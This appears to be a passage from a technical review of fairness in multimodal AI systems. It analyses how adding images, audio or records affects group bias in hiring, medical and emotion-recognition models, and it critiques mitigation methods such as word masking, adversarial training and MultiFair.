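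Llama 3.2 Vision guessed 99.0 percent of the time on the questions about roles and status, and this rate differed by at most 0.7 percentage points between groups. A small gap is almost inevitable when the overall rate is this high, because no group's rate can exceed 100 percent.

This gap also doesn't measure what the model guesses. A model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have a gap of zero, because it would fail to answer "Cannot tell" equally often for men and women. Questions about nurses and doctors have no answer that counts as adverse, so the benchmark's other group comparison excludes them too. An auditor would have to compare the labels themselves to find the stereotype.

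When rates are low, a small gap can be a large ratio. Qwen3-VL gave an unfavorable hiring answer for 0.3 percent of women and 1.4 percent of men. The gap is 1.1 points, but men received such answers 4.8 times as often. Khazaie and colleagues recommend reporting both the gap and the ratio. They did not calculate margins of error, which matter at rates this low.

Of the 21 multiple-choice questions about hiring, 15 stated the evidence needed to answer them. For example, one might say that the person was qualified for a role and ask whether to invite them to an interview. The researchers did not score these 15 questions separately, but Ovis2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL answered at least 95 percent of all hiring questions correctly. Even if all their errors were on the 15 questions, they followed the stated evidence at least 93 percent of the time.

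Two other models did worse. Llama 3.2 Vision was right on 54.2 percent of the hiring questions. Given that it almost never said "Cannot tell" when it should have, it must have followed the stated evidence between 62 and 76 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was right on 67.4 percent. It usually said "Cannot tell" when it should have, so it must have missed at least a quarter of the questions that stated the evidence. The 15 questions that stated the evidence offered only two answers, neither of them "Cannot tell", and the benchmark marks any unlisted answer as wrong. GPT-5.2 may therefore have declined to judge people instead of rejecting qualified ones.

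These results are mildly reassuring for employers about several models, because clear evidence in the text usually determined the answer. But the questions stated a conclusion, such as "qualified", that a recruiter normally has to draw from a résumé. A face may have more influence when the qualifications are mixed or ambiguous.

### When the direction of bias reverses

Even if a text bias and a photo bias offset each other in one version of a model, an update can change either one. To test how much the text bias varies, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles. The profiles in each pair were identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The models had to decide whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. The researchers also compared men's and women's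 names on thirteen of the models.

The table shows gaps in invitation rates, in percentage points, for five of the models. A positive gap means the model invited candidates with White or male names more often, and an asterisk marks a gap whose 95 percent interval excludes zero.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
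| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names and four had no significant gap, though two of the nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the gaps are small. The largest, Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, corresponds to an adverse impact ratio of about 0.79 for men, just under the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

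Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models with human values caused the reversal, but they did not test any training method. The evidence for older models also comes from a single model, so it doesn't establish that 2023 models in general favored White applicants. Still, the results show that the direction of bias can differ between models from the same company.

Biases that cancel out in one version of a system may therefore not cancel out in the next. Suppose a system's text bias adds 0.3 points to White applicants' scores and its photo bias adds 0.3 points to Black applicants' scores, so the gap is zero. If an update reverses only the text bias, the system will favor Black applicants by 0.6 points. The update might also change the photo bias, and nobody can predict the combined gap from the old test.

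Many decisions can also change with the name even when the gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini invited only the White-named applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 904. These counts nearly cancel, but the model made different decisions about equally qualified applicants in 7.4 percent of pairs. Some of those differences may reflect other associations of the names, or instability in the model, instead of race. Comparing two White names, or submitting the same profile twice, would have shown how many of the differences had these other causes.

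### Models from late 2026

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues measured instability in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026). They gave 572 real CVs, without photos, to GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol and added a line with a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly with any of these.

The models' scores varied too much between runs for this to rule out small biases. When the researchers submitted unchanged CVs seven times, an average of 29.6 percent of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five dropped out of the shortlist in any one run, compared with 18.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Stating that an applicant was a woman instead of a man raised the score GPT-6 Luna gave by 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant. JEV, which picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, was much more stable, and the same change raised the score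 it gave by 0.12 points, which was statistically significant.

The experiments with photos used older models. The newest were GPT-5.2 in *FairLens* and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the face-editing study. In the résumé experiment by Yu and colleagues, the newest were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. None of the experiments included a GPT-6 model, so they don't show how a photo would affect the models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested on text.

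*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes a small pilot from October that gave frontier multimodal models deliberately irrelevant images in a hiring task. The models could identify the images when asked, but did not consistently use them in their hiring judgments. The researchers abandoned the larger experiment and treat the pilot as a technical check, not as evidence about bias. Still, if a new model's scores stay the same when the face changes, the model may be ignoring the photo in that setup, and a different prompt could make it use the photo.

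## Does adding channels make decisions fairer outside hiring?

Unlike a face photo in hiring, which contains little or no evidence of ability, an extra channel in medicine often supplies evidence that the others lack, so it could reduce errors for every group. Accuracy rose in most of the studies that tested adding channels, but the gaps between groups shrank in some cases and grew in others.

### Hospital admission and intensive care

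*The Multimodal Paradox* describes two models that make predictions about emergency department patients. The first predicts whether the hospital will admit a patient or send them home. The researchers trained it on chest X-rays alone, then trained new versions with up to seven channels, including vital signs, diagnostic codes and details of the patient's arrival. The second predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. It started with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and later versions added clinical events and vital signs.

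Both models became more accurate as they gained channels, but in the first, the gap between White and non-White patients in predicted admissions widened. The X-ray model was barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.513) and predicted admission for practically everyone, so both groups had the same rate. Once added channels helped the model tell patients apart, that gap of zero could only stay the same or grow.

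A more useful comparison is with the most biased single channel, the triage record. From that record alone, the model predicted admission for 58.6 percent of White patients and 54.5 percent of non-White patients, a gap of 4.1 points. The biases compounded only if the full model's gap was larger. The paper plots the full model's rates but doesn't report the numbers, so it doesn't establish whether this happened.

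For intensive care, the researchers report that extra channels improved fairness because selection rates and true-positive rates rose, but these rates can rise for every group without narrowing the gap between groups. The table gives the results for each channel alone, in percent, with White patients first.

| Channel | AUROC | Predicted to need intensive care | Gap | True-positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
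| ECG | 0.618 | 6.3 / 4.7 | 1.6 | 10.3 / 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Events | 0.614 | 13.8 / 10.4 | 3.4 | 16.5 / 16.1 | 0.4 |
| Vital signs | 0.799 | 45.0 / 29.7 | 15.3 | 69.4 / 56.5 | 12.9 |

Vital signs are the most accurate channel but also the most unequal. If adding them moved the combined model toward the bottom row, the rates would rise for both groups, but the gaps would grow severalfold. The change would still help many patients in both groups. The ECG model misses 90 percent of the White patients who need intensive care and 92 percent of the non-White patients, while the vital-signs model misses 31 and 44 percent.

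A gap in selection rates may also reflect a real difference in how ill the patients were. The true-positive rate partly accounts for this, but patients here are labeled as needing intensive care if the hospital provided it. If doctors sent too few non-White patients to intensive care, the labels contain that bias.

### Text in place of images, and missing channels

Both models worked from text rather than directly from X-ray images or ECG traces. A small vision-language model wrote a report on each X-ray, another model described each ECG in words, and templates turned the structured records into sentences. A medical text encoder then converted each description into an embedding, and the system joined the embeddings.

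The X-ray channel may have performed so badly because the generated reports left out useful details that the images contained. Converting the images to reports could also have removed visual clues to race, or added biases from the model that wrote the reports. The results therefore apply to systems that combine text descriptions, and may not carry over to systems that combine images with text.

In the missing-channel test mentioned earlier, the researchers removed each patient's channels at random, each with the same probability. At a probability of 0.1, about 52 percent of patients with seven channels lose at least one, as do 27 percent of patients with three. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy at this level to the loss of one or two minor channels, but the most informative channel was as likely to be removed as any other.

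If the researchers again judged fairness by whether the rates rose or fell, the decline they report means the models identified fewer patients, and the gap between groups may not have grown.

Random removal also leaves out a likely cause of unfairness in real hospitals, where some patients lack tests because they cannot afford them. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of sick patients who have had a scan and 60 percent of those who haven't. If 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of another lack the scan, the model detects 78 percent of the first group and 74 percent of the second. Removing scans at random from 20 percent of everyone would give both groups 76 percent, so the evaluation would show no gap.

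### Scans and health records

An older medical study, *RadFusion* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2021), reports enough figures to apply the strict definitions. It uses one model to detect blood clots in the lungs from CT scans and another to detect them from health records. It then averages the two predicted probabilities, whereas Zubair and colleagues adjust how the channels learn during training. On *RadFusion*'s 190 test cases, accuracy was 68.9 percent with scans alone, 83.7 percent with records alone and 89.0 percent with both.

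The next table shows the gaps in true-positive rates, in percentage points, and which group had the higher rate. The second set of results leaves out 28 patients who had only very small clots, which doctors often don't treat.

| Cases | Groups | Scans | Records | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gender | Women, 5.2 | Women, 11.6 | Women, 5.9 | Dilution |
| All | Race | Non-White, 15.8 | Non-White, 0.9 | Non-White, 3.0 | Dilution |
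| All | Age | Over 80, 8.0 | 80 or under, 4.8 | 80 or under, 1.5 | Cancellation |
| Larger clots | Gender | Women, 10.0 | Women, 4.4 | Women, 0.8 | Smaller than both |
| Larger clots | Race | Non-White, 17.8 | White, 7.6 | Non-White, 1.7 | Cancellation |
| Larger clots | Age | Over 80, 4.7 | 80 or under, 0.6 | Over 80, 2.3 | Dilution |

The fourth row fits none of the three definitions, because both channels favored women but the combined gap was smaller than either channel's. Taking a weighted average of the channels' scores cannot do this to the gap in average scores, but it can do it to the gap in detection rates, which depend on how many patients score above a cutoff. The combined model detected 95.5 percent of the women's clots and 94.7 percent of the men's, and rates this close to 100 percent leave little room for a gap. Part of the improvement came with more false alarms, since the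 combined model correctly cleared 83.8 percent of healthy patients in this comparison, while the records model cleared 88.8 percent.

The cancellation by age clearly illustrates the definition but is weak evidence of a real effect. The combined model's percentages correspond to finding 34 of 39 clots in patients over 80 and 63 of 71 in younger patients. Finding one more clot in the older group would have reversed the direction of the gap. Even the scan model's eight-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about ten points. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that fusion improved accuracy without introducing large gaps, and note that it did not consistently improve fairness.

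### Emotion recognition with words, voice and face

Schmitz and colleagues trained an emotion-recognition network on every combination of text, audio and video. They used 7,380 clips from IEMOCAP, a collection of scripted and improvised conversations, and five emotions, so guessing would be right about 20 percent of the time. In the table, the F1 gap is the average difference between men and women in F1 score, and the opportunity gap is the average difference in their true-positive rates.

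| Channels | Accuracy (%) | F1 gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 65.3 | 1.01 | 1.43 |
| Audio | 28.6 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Video | 23.0 | 4.63 | 2.32 |
| Text and audio | 65.8 | 1.86 | 2.21 |
| Text and video | 65.3 | 2.77 | 3.24 |
| Audio and video | 30.1 | 1.91 | 2.22 |
| All three | 65.2 | 2.14 | 2.68 |

Text alone had the smallest gap on both measures and supplied nearly all of the accuracy. Adding audio and video widened the gaps without improving accuracy. Booth and colleagues found a similar pattern in mock interviews.

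The strict label for the three-channel model depends on the measure. Its F1 gap lies between those of text and video, which is dilution, but its opportunity gap is larger than that of any single channel, which is compounding. Text and audio together compounded the bias on both measures. (The paper's conclusion names audio and video as the best pair, but its own results show that text and audio were far more accurate.)

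These differences are too small to support a general rule. Each of the five recording sessions had one man and one woman, and all the test clips came from the fifth session. The "gender gap" is thus a difference between two people, one of whom may have expressed emotions more clearly.

The comparison also favored text. Schmitz and colleagues used a text encoder built to recognize emotions and trained it further on these conversations, while their video encoder came from a system for recognizing individual faces. They acknowledge that some of the apparent bias in audio and video may come from how little those models had learned.

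The gap was larger for anger than the averages suggest. Every model that received text had an F1 score for anger about 10 points lower for women than for men. The text model's published figure is 1.01, but a 10-point gap for one of the five emotions would bring the average size of the gaps to at least 2. Gaps in opposite directions therefore probably offset one another in the published figure.

### A newer test in three languages

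*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models that accept speech. Its dialogue is matched across English, Japanese and German, which makes it easier to separate the effect of language from differences between datasets. Five models had to identify one of seven emotions, first from speech alone and then from speech with a correct transcript.

Pang and colleagues averaged four gender gaps, in true-positive rate, false-positive rate, F1 score and accuracy. Adding the transcript reduced this average in three models and increased it in two. It fell most in Voxtral-Mini-3B, from 5.55 to 3.30 points, and rose most in Ultravox-0.4, from 1.94 to 4.93. F1 scores rose in four of the five models, including both in which the average gap grew.

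Whether the gap grew or shrank with the transcript also depended on the language. In Qwen2-Audio, it grew in English but shrank in German and Japanese. GPT-4o-mini's audio model showed the opposite pattern in all three languages.

Pang and colleagues did not test the transcript alone, so its gap is unknown and none of these results can have a strict label.

The benchmark's creators also propose a training objective that adds a penalty for unequal errors:

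L = average error + λ × (largest gender gap in error across the languages)²

Suppose women's and men's average errors are 1.3 and 1.1 in English, and 1.6 and 1.2 in Japanese. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.4, and the penalty is λ times the square of the larger gap, or λ × 0.16. Using the largest gap prevents good results in one language from compensating for bad results in another. The weight λ starts at zero so that the model can learn the task first. After each check on separate data, training subtracts a tolerance of 0.02 from the measured gap and adds half the result to λ, keeping λ between 0 and 10. A measured gap of 0.12 would raise λ by 0.05.

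Pang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio with this objective and compared the results with those of ordinary training on the same data. With speech alone, the average gap fell from 4.97 to 4.34 points. With the transcript, it rose slightly, from 3.42 to 3.53, although the F1 score improved from 56.1 to 57.7. The gap in true-positive rates fell from 9.50 to 7.08 points, but the gap in accuracy doubled from 1.22 to 2.53. The penalty acts on the training error, which differs from all four gaps.

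A stronger penalty can also equalize the groups by making the model worse for both. With λ fixed at 10, the average gap with the transcript fell to 2.52 points, but accuracy was 31.0 percent, compared with 58.7 percent when λ could change. Pang and colleagues report results from one random seed, so the difference between 3.42 and 3.53 could easily be due to chance.

### Executives' voices and stock prices

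Companies hold earnings calls to discuss their results with investors. *An Empirical Investigation of Bias in the Multimodal Analysis of Financial Earnings* (Sawhney, Aggarwal and Shah, 2021) studied a model that uses these calls to predict how much a company's share price will fluctuate afterwards. The data covered 559 calls from 2017, and 88 percent of the speakers were men. The paper measured bias as the model's mean squared error on women's calls minus its error on men's.

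| Days after the call | Gap, voice | Gap, transcript | Gap, both | Overall error, better channel | Overall error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.662 | 0.644 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.390 | 0.362 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.252 | 0.308 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.208 | 0.185 |

Sawhney and colleagues conclude that adding speech perpetuates gender bias. Voice had a larger gap than the transcript in every row, and 13 of the 26 voice features differed significantly between men and women. But combining the two gave a smaller gap than either alone in three of the four rows, and the gap compounded only at 15 days.

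The gap between women's and men's errors followed overall accuracy. Adding the second channel made predictions more accurate at 3, 7 and 30 days, and errors fell more on women's calls, where they were larger to begin with. At 15 days, predictions became less accurate and errors rose more on women's calls. The three reductions in the gap did not come from opposite biases cancelling out, because both channels had larger errors for women.

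The test data included only about 16 calls by women, so a few companies with unpredictable share prices could have produced the whole gap. The 15-day result also varied considerably between training runs. A larger error does not necessarily disadvantage the executive, since the model may predict too much fluctuation or too little.

### Photos of students and tests of single channels

Two other studies compare channels without adding one to another. *Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to recommend one of two students for an opportunity such as a scholarship. The prompt described the students as equally qualified but included no academic records. The students' generated portraits differed in one trait, such as race, health or family income.

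For GPT-4o, Li and colleagues also replaced the portraits with written descriptions. For race, the model's choices departed from an even split by 0.009 with descriptions and 0.187 with portraits. If the model always chose someone, those figures mean splits of about 51 to 49 and 69 to 31. Departures for income and health were also significantly larger with portraits, but those for gender and hobbies were not. Most of the ten models in the main test favored healthier students and those from poorer families.

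The researchers describe images as a "backdoor" around safety training that focuses on text. This explanation is plausible, but their measure counts a refusal to choose as perfectly neutral. If GPT-4o refused more often when it read an explicit racial label, its text score would look fair even if the choices it did make were biased. The experiment also replaced the description with an image, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has both. The model had no records to compare, so it had little besides the portraits on which to base a choice.

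*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept text, images, audio and video, with one kind of input per task. Differences between age groups and between men and women were generally largest for audio. Phi-4 Multimodal correctly identified the gender of 95.0 percent of women's voices in one dataset but 1.7 percent of men's. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated age to within five years for 95.0 percent of speakers aged 18 to 29, but for no more than 25.8 percent in any older group.

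Accuracy on images could be just as unequal across groups. When Qwen2.5-Omni classified skin tone on a six-point scale, it chose type 3 for 99.8 percent of the photos. Elobaid accepted answers within one step of the correct type, so the model scored 100 percent for types 2 to 4 and zero for the rest. Phi-4's result for voices has a similar cause, since it answered "female" for nearly all of them. Both models did well on the groups for which their usual answer counted as correct. Adding audio would not necessarily bring such a gap into another task, especially with Gemini, which identified gender from voices in that dataset with 99.6 percent accuracy.

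### Why the results disagree

The table compares the studies by the strict definitions. "Undetermined" means that the published figures don't allow a label.

| Setting | Channels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission, *The Multimodal Paradox* | X-ray reports and six kinds of record | Racial gap in selection rates | Wider than with X-rays alone; undetermined |
| Intensive care, same study | ECG, events, vital signs | Racial gap in selection rates | Rates rose; undetermined |
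| Lung clots, Zhou and colleagues | CT scans, health records | Gaps in true-positive rates, all cases | Dilution for gender and race; cancellation for age |
| Emotion, Schmitz and colleagues | Text, audio, video | Gender gaps in F1 and true-positive rate | Dilution for F1; compounding for true-positive rate |
| Emotion, Pang and colleagues | Speech, transcript | Average of four gender gaps | Smaller in three models, larger in two; undetermined |
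| Share prices, Sawhney and colleagues | Voice, transcript | Gender gap in error | Smaller than both channels at three time spans; compounding at one |
| Choosing students, Li and colleagues | Portrait instead of description | Uneven choices by race | More uneven with portraits; not fusion |
| Recognition tasks, Elobaid | One at a time | Spread of accuracy across groups | Audio usually worst for age and gender; not fusion |
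| Speech transcription, Nachesa and colleagues | Sound, video of a face | Gap in word errors between faces | Zero with sound alone, up to 4.05 points with video; undetermined |

Whether an added channel makes decisions fairer depends on the task, because the channel can help only if it contains relevant evidence that the model can use. Adding health records greatly improved clot detection, which left fewer missed cases that could fall unequally across patient groups. When a speech recognizer already transcribes a clean recording well, adding the speaker's face doesn't improve the transcript, but it gives the recognizer a new way to treat speakers differently.

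How people are grouped can matter as much as which measure is used. In the face-swap experiment by Nachesa and colleagues, the 4.05-point gap appeared between combinations of gender and ethnicity, but neither trait alone produced a significant gap with the same recordings and recognizer.

The order in which channels are added can change whether a given channel seems to cause bias or reduce it, even when the final model is the same. Schmitz and colleagues' results show this best, because they tested every combination. Adding audio to text raised the F1 gap from 1.01 to 1.86, but adding audio to text and video lowered it from 2.77 to 2.14. *The Multimodal Paradox* started with X-rays and ECGs, whose small gaps in selection rates could make later versions look less fair by comparison.

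## How can the combined bias be reduced?

Developers can reduce the combined bias by dropping a channel, cleaning each channel before the model combines them, changing how the model learns from the channels together, or changing how it merges separate predictions. Anyone who controls the inputs can drop or clean a channel, but changing the training requires access to the model's weights.

### Dropping a channel

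Leaving out a channel works best when that channel adds bias but little evidence, as the voice and face did in the mock interviews. But in the study of lung clots, dropping the health records would have made the model much less accurate.

Dropping a channel also does little to reduce bias if another channel reveals the same attribute. The FairCVdb models that scored candidates using only résumé fields and biographies had about as large a gender divergence as the network that also received photos.

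### Cleaning each channel

A developer who wants to keep a channel can try to remove its signs of gender. The earlier experiments did this by altering photo features, standardizing interview measures within each gender, and deleting the measures that best predicted gender.

To find which words to remove from biographies, Peña and colleagues (2025) trained a network on gender-biased scores and applied integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. They took the 20 most influential words in each résumé and identified those that appeared most often for men and for women in each of four job sectors. The lists for women included "husband", "children" and "family". The researchers replaced the listed words and all names with a blank marker and retrained the network on the same biased scores.

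The table shows their results for a shortlist of 500, with BERT as the text encoder. It also includes adversarial training, which does not change the text but discourages the network from representing gender.

| Labels and method | Adverse impact ratio | Share of the true top 500 found |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased labels | 0.95 | 78.2% |
| Biased labels | 0.44 | 71.2% |
| Biased labels, words masked | 0.97 | 75.4% |
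| Biased labels, adversarial training | 0.85 | 83.0% |

Masking almost equalized the shortlist, and the applicants on it were better qualified. The shortlist still included fewer of the best applicants than the one produced by training on unbiased labels, perhaps because some of the masked words were relevant to the job. In the education sector, for example, the masked words associated with men included "engineering" and "economics".

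### Why clean channels can still combine into a biased model

Suppose a developer cleans the fields, biography and photo until a probe can predict gender from any one of them with only 60 percent accuracy. If the remaining clues follow bell curves, that accuracy corresponds to a standardized gap of 0.5 between men and women. If the clues are also independent, the three channels together give a gap of 0.5 × √3 = 0.87, which raises accuracy to 67 percent. Ten such channels would give a gap of 1.58 and 79 percent accuracy. Each channel could therefore pass a test that the combination fails. In the extreme case, as in the earlier example of same-sex marriages, two channels together fully reveal an attribute even though neither reveals anything about it alone.

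A model can also recover information from one channel after the developer has removed it from another. For example, once the photo no longer reveals gender, the biography encoder may learn the penalty from the mention of the women's hockey team, as described earlier. *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the recovery of removed information after fusion as an open privacy problem. It also describes a study that traced bias in recommender systems to models picking up sensitive information repeatedly across channels.

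Near-equal selection rates in each channel may not carry over to the combined model. Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes give an example in *FairReFuse* (2024), which covers detecting depression in video blogs. After they cleaned each channel, the ratio between the two genders' selection rates was 0.97 for the voice model and 1.12 for the face model, where 1 is equal. When they combined the cleaned channels, the ratio was 1.29, further from 1 than in either channel alone and further than the 0.92 for fusion without cleaning. Three other measures of group fairness did improve compared with uncleaned fusion.

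### Adversarial training with gradient reversal

One response is to remove gender after the channels join. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did this with a network that scores FairCVdb applicants from their résumé fields and biographies. Two layers process the biography embedding, the result joins the fields, and two shared layers turn everything into a list of numbers, z. One output predicts the score from z, and another predicts gender. The total error is

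L = L_score + λ × L_gender

where λ sets the importance of the gender task.

On its own, this would teach the network to represent gender more clearly. The gradient reversal layer, between z and the gender output, prevents that. It leaves z unchanged when the network makes a prediction, but multiplies the corrections passed back during training by −1. The gender output therefore learns to detect gender as well as it can, while the shared layers learn to make gender harder to detect.

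Suppose increasing one weight in the shared layers reduces the score error at a rate of 0.3 and the gender error at a rate of 0.5. Training would normally increase this weight. With reversal and λ = 0.2, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the weight still grows, but more slowly. With λ = 1, the net benefit is −0.2, so training reduces the weight. Training therefore keeps features that help predict the score and reveal little about gender, and removes those that mainly reveal gender.

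The gender output may fail to predict gender because it is too weak, even if z still contains the information. Training a new probe on z afterwards would test this, but Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report only the effects on scores and shortlists.

### Choosing between accuracy and fairness

A larger λ usually means less gender bias but a worse fit to the labels, so somebody has to choose a compromise. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys searched for settings that minimized

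J = mean absolute error + α × divergence between men's and women's scores

They repeated the search for several values of α from 0 to 5, with 50 trials for each value. They kept only the settings on the Pareto front, meaning that no other setting had both a lower error and a lower divergence. From these they chose the setting with the lowest divergence whose error was at most 30 percent above that of the best setting for α = 0, or 10 percent for biographies without explicit gender terms. For example, if the best setting for α = 0 had an error of 0.040, the limits would be 0.052 and 0.044.

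This error measures how far the model's scores are from the biased labels, so the limit restricts how far the model can move away from discriminatory scores. A fairer model could exceed the limit just because its scores are less discriminatory.

The next table shows their results averaged over nine text encoders. "Scrubbed" biographies are the blinded ones described earlier. The last two columns show how many of the 51 women and 49 men in the true top 100 were also in the model's top 100.

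| Biographies | Training | Divergence | Ratio of women to men in the top 100 | Best women found | Best men found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.227 | 0.28 | 40% | 93% |
| Original | Adversarial | 0.092 | 0.55 | 61% | 91% |
| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 0.022 | 0.75 | 66% | 82% |
| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 0.024 | 0.76 | 69% | 88% |

With the original biographies, adversarial training reduced the divergence for all nine encoders, but scrubbing the text reduced it much more. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text did not make the shortlist more equal on average, though it raised the number of top applicants found from about 74 to 78 out of 100. Even with scrubbed text, only two of the nine encoders reached a ratio of 0.8 under either kind of training. But a shortlist of 100 is small enough that random selection with even odds would produce a split of 57 to 43 or worse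 about one time in five.

Adversarial training also lowered the error for eight of the nine encoders on original biographies. The ordinary networks had no direct way to suppress gender, so the selection procedure probably favored settings for them that fit the labels poorly. The lower error therefore doesn't show that removing gender helps a network fit biased labels.

The main trade-off also appeared in the 2025 study, where removing words produced the more equal shortlist and adversarial training found more of the best applicants. However, the results for adversarial training differed between the two studies. With BERT and original biographies, the divergence was 0.042 in 2025 and 0.131 in 2026. The longer shortlist in 2025 cannot explain this gap, because divergence is measured across all applicants. The studies used different losses, tuning and adversarial methods. Peña and colleagues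 also attached their gender classifier to a layer that processes only the biography, before the fields join. During joint training, that placement removes gender clues from the biography alone, so it could miss clues that appear only when the fields are combined.

One result from 2025 is suspiciously good. The adversarial network, trained on biased labels, found 83.0 percent of the best applicants, while the network trained on unbiased labels found 78.2 percent. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing gender made the adversarial network rely more on other features. But using gender would not have helped the other network predict unbiased labels, so the adversarial network's extra output may have improved training in some way unrelated to gender, or the results may vary from run to run. Neither study reports repeated runs.

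### Adjusting channels and groups together

The methods described so far hide gender from the model, but a hospital may want a model that keeps group differences and diagnoses every group well. MultiFair, a medical method by Zubair and colleagues, therefore changes how fast each encoder learns. It builds on earlier remedies for channel dominance, which slow learning in the dominant channel.

At each step, MultiFair measures how much the AUROC of each channel has changed. The encoder's update is then multiplied by

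B = 1.2 × (change in the other channels) ÷ (change in all channels)

If the AUROC changes by 0.03 for clinical notes and by 0.01 for eye scans, the factor is 1.2 × 0.01/0.04 = 0.3 for the notes and 0.9 for the scans. A further penalty applies when an encoder's gradient points in a different direction from the fusion module's.

MultiFair also keeps a running average of each channel's AUROC for each group. If the combined model's best and worst groups differ by more than a set threshold, such as 0.04, MultiFair rescales the encoders' updates again and adds a penalty for the gap. Otherwise, it only continues to balance the channels.

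Zubair and colleagues tested the method on two collections of 10,000 patients each, about half of whom had glaucoma, and on a collection of chest X-rays. The table shows the share of sick patients each model detected when it correctly cleared 90 percent of healthy ones. Plain fusion simply joins the encoders' outputs.

| Data | Plain fusion, women / men | Gap | MultiFair, women / men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
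| Two kinds of eye scan | 56.6% / 62.1% | 5.5 | 65.2% / 68.4% | 3.2 |
| Eye image and clinical note | 63.0% / 66.9% | 3.9 | 69.9% / 73.0% | 3.1 |
| Front and side chest X-rays | 44.3% / 45.4% | 1.0 | 46.6% / 46.9% | 0.3 |

Detection improved for both genders in all three datasets, which is better than closing a gap by making one group worse off. The evidence that the gaps shrank is weaker because the 95 percent intervals over six runs overlap in every row.

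The main fairness score in the study also mixes accuracy with equality. It divides the overall AUROC by one plus the groups' distances from it, so a model can score higher even when the gap between groups is wider. This happened with the eye images and notes, where MultiFair raised the AUROC from 89.2 to 91.3 percent compared with the best plain fusion, but the difference between men and women grew from 1.6 to 2.1 points. Zubair and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always have the smallest gaps in selection or error rates, and explain that it optimizes ranking instead.

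The ablation, which switches off parts of the method, is more informative about the cause of bias. On the two kinds of eye scan, balancing only the channels left a gap of 6 to 7 points between men's and women's AUROC. Adjusting only for groups gave both genders an AUROC of about 77 percent, which was more equal but less accurate. Using both gave the best overall accuracy and a smaller gap than balancing the channels alone. Fixing channel dominance therefore may not close the gap between groups.

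The balancing rule may work less well for hiring than for medical scans. It boosts any channel whose AUROC changes slowly, even if the model has little left to learn from that channel. Medical scans probably all contain some evidence of disease, but in hiring, boosting the face-photo encoder could mainly strengthen a proxy for gender.

### Learning without group labels

Gradient reversal and MultiFair both need each person's gender or race during training. In *FairSSL*, Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026) propose a method whose training objective uses neither attribute. It uses self-supervised learning, in which encoders learn general features from matching inputs before a classifier learns the task.

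FairSSL starts from an existing method called VICReg, whose objective has three terms. One keeps the embeddings from collapsing to a single point, another reduces overlap between their dimensions, and the third places matching inputs close together. Cheong and colleagues adapt the third term to recordings of different lengths. They cut each recording into segments, average the segments of one channel into a vector ẑ, and compare it with each of the N segments zⱼ in the other channel:

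I = (1/N) × Σⱼ ‖ẑ − zⱼ‖²

One version compares a person's voice only with that person's own video, and a second also compares it with other people's videos. A third pairs only people with the same diagnosis, and the fourth alternates between the second and third.

Bringing people's embeddings closer together is meant to improve fairness by also bringing the average embeddings of men and women closer. Cheong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference in selection rates between groups, which depends on the gap between the groups' average scores and the spread of scores within each group. The limit is small when everyone has a similar score, so a model could achieve this by failing to tell sick people from healthy ones.

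That possibility matters for the results on D-Vlog, a set of 961 video blogs in which 58 percent of the speakers are depressed. The version that compares each person only with themselves had an accuracy of 0.58, an F1 score of 0.73 and equal selection rates. A model that called everyone depressed would score almost the same. The ratio of selection rates was 1.41 with VICReg and 0.74 with the version that also compares different people, which is almost as unequal in the opposite direction, since 1/1.41 is 0.71. The version that pairs people by diagnosis did better, with a ratio of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.60.

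Two of the study's other measures are unreliable. Its "equal opportunity" figures should compare true-positive rates, but for 15 of the 18 methods tested on D-Vlog they are about 2.2 times the ratio of selection rates. True-positive rates would not follow selection rates this closely across unrelated networks. The overall fairness score takes an absolute value, so past a certain point a more unfair model gets a better score. The method CoMM, for example, scores 0.47 but would score −0.47 without the absolute value.

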